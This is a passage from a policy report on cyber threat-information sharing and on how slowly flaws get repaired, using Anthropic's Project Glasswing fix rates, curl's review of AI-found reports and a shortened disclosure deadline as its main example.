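Recipients often can't tell these cases apart, so their first response should be safe in both. They can search their logs for the address immediately but wait for a second source before blocking it. They should not require a second source for every item, because feeds overlap so little that many genuine items would never get one. Expiry dates also help with abandoned addresses.

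The host can rate items or their senders. CISA attaches an opinion score to each item so that participants can filter out the doubtful ones. An attacker could earn a good rating by sending many true but unimportant items and then send a false one, so a person should check even a trusted sender's report before anyone shuts down an essential service because of it.

### When recipients cannot repair what they learn

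Even an accurate, timely report of a flaw protects nobody until someone acts on it. The clearest figures come from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws with AI. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a firm that sells vulnerability data, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger as of 2 November. Citing the same review, Poireault (2026) adds in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 flaws to maintainers. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the flaws they knew of.

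Anthropic's own count of 629 fixes gives about 12 per cent. That count includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the ledger marks 217 of the 629 as fixed. The choice of count also changes the trend.

| | VulnCheck's September review | 2 November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 | +45% |
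| Marked fixed in the ledger | 202 | 217 | +7% |
| Fixed, by Anthropic's broader count | 421 | 629 | +49% |

VulnCheck used the narrower count and concluded that fixes had stalled. By the broader count, fixes grew by about the same percentage as discoveries, although the gap in absolute numbers widened. Anthropic labels findings as duplicates when two of its own turn out to be the same flaw, but VulnCheck treated a jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first.

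Neither count is complete. The ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft fix in their own software, and a released fix protects only the users who install it. Many maintainers had also had little time to fix the flaws, since more than half of those reported appeared in the ledger after the September review. Still, most of the reported flaws had no known fix.

#### Why repair is slow

People have to check what the AI finds. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000 by hand. In *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), it described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity". Outside security firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they examined, but that figure covers only about a sixth of the total and includes real flaws that maintainers already knew about or won't fix.

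Maintainers have to check the reports again. The project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34, it rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026) reports that curl's maintainer has also credited Anthropic with finding a significant flaw, which the project fixed in October. Severity ratings make it harder to decide what to fix first. Among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

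AI could also help with the repairs, but it is not yet reliable without supervision. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested two models from earlier in 2026 on six serious flaws. The models rarely closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, and AI may already be able to fix simpler flaws, since these six were unusually complex.

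#### Anthropic's response

Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's request for comment when the article appeared. A week after the review, it announced a policy change that addresses the delay, though it doesn't mention VulnCheck. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally disclose serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that models increasingly find the same flaws independently, so a flaw is unlikely to stay private for three months. The company will agree to longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure, and will include a fix or mitigation with its reports where it can.

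The shorter deadline may push maintainers to act, but it could also expose users whose software still has no fix. A state that receives early notice of an unfixed flaw should therefore ask for a mitigation as well as the disclosure date, so that its hospitals can at least disconnect the program before the flaw becomes public.

States can overwhelm one another in the same way. If a national agency can get its hospitals to repair 10 flaws a month and its allies report 40, the backlog grows by 30 a month. The allies would do better to agree on a pace with the agency, as Anthropic does with maintainers before sending them many findings, and to start with the flaws that attackers are already using.
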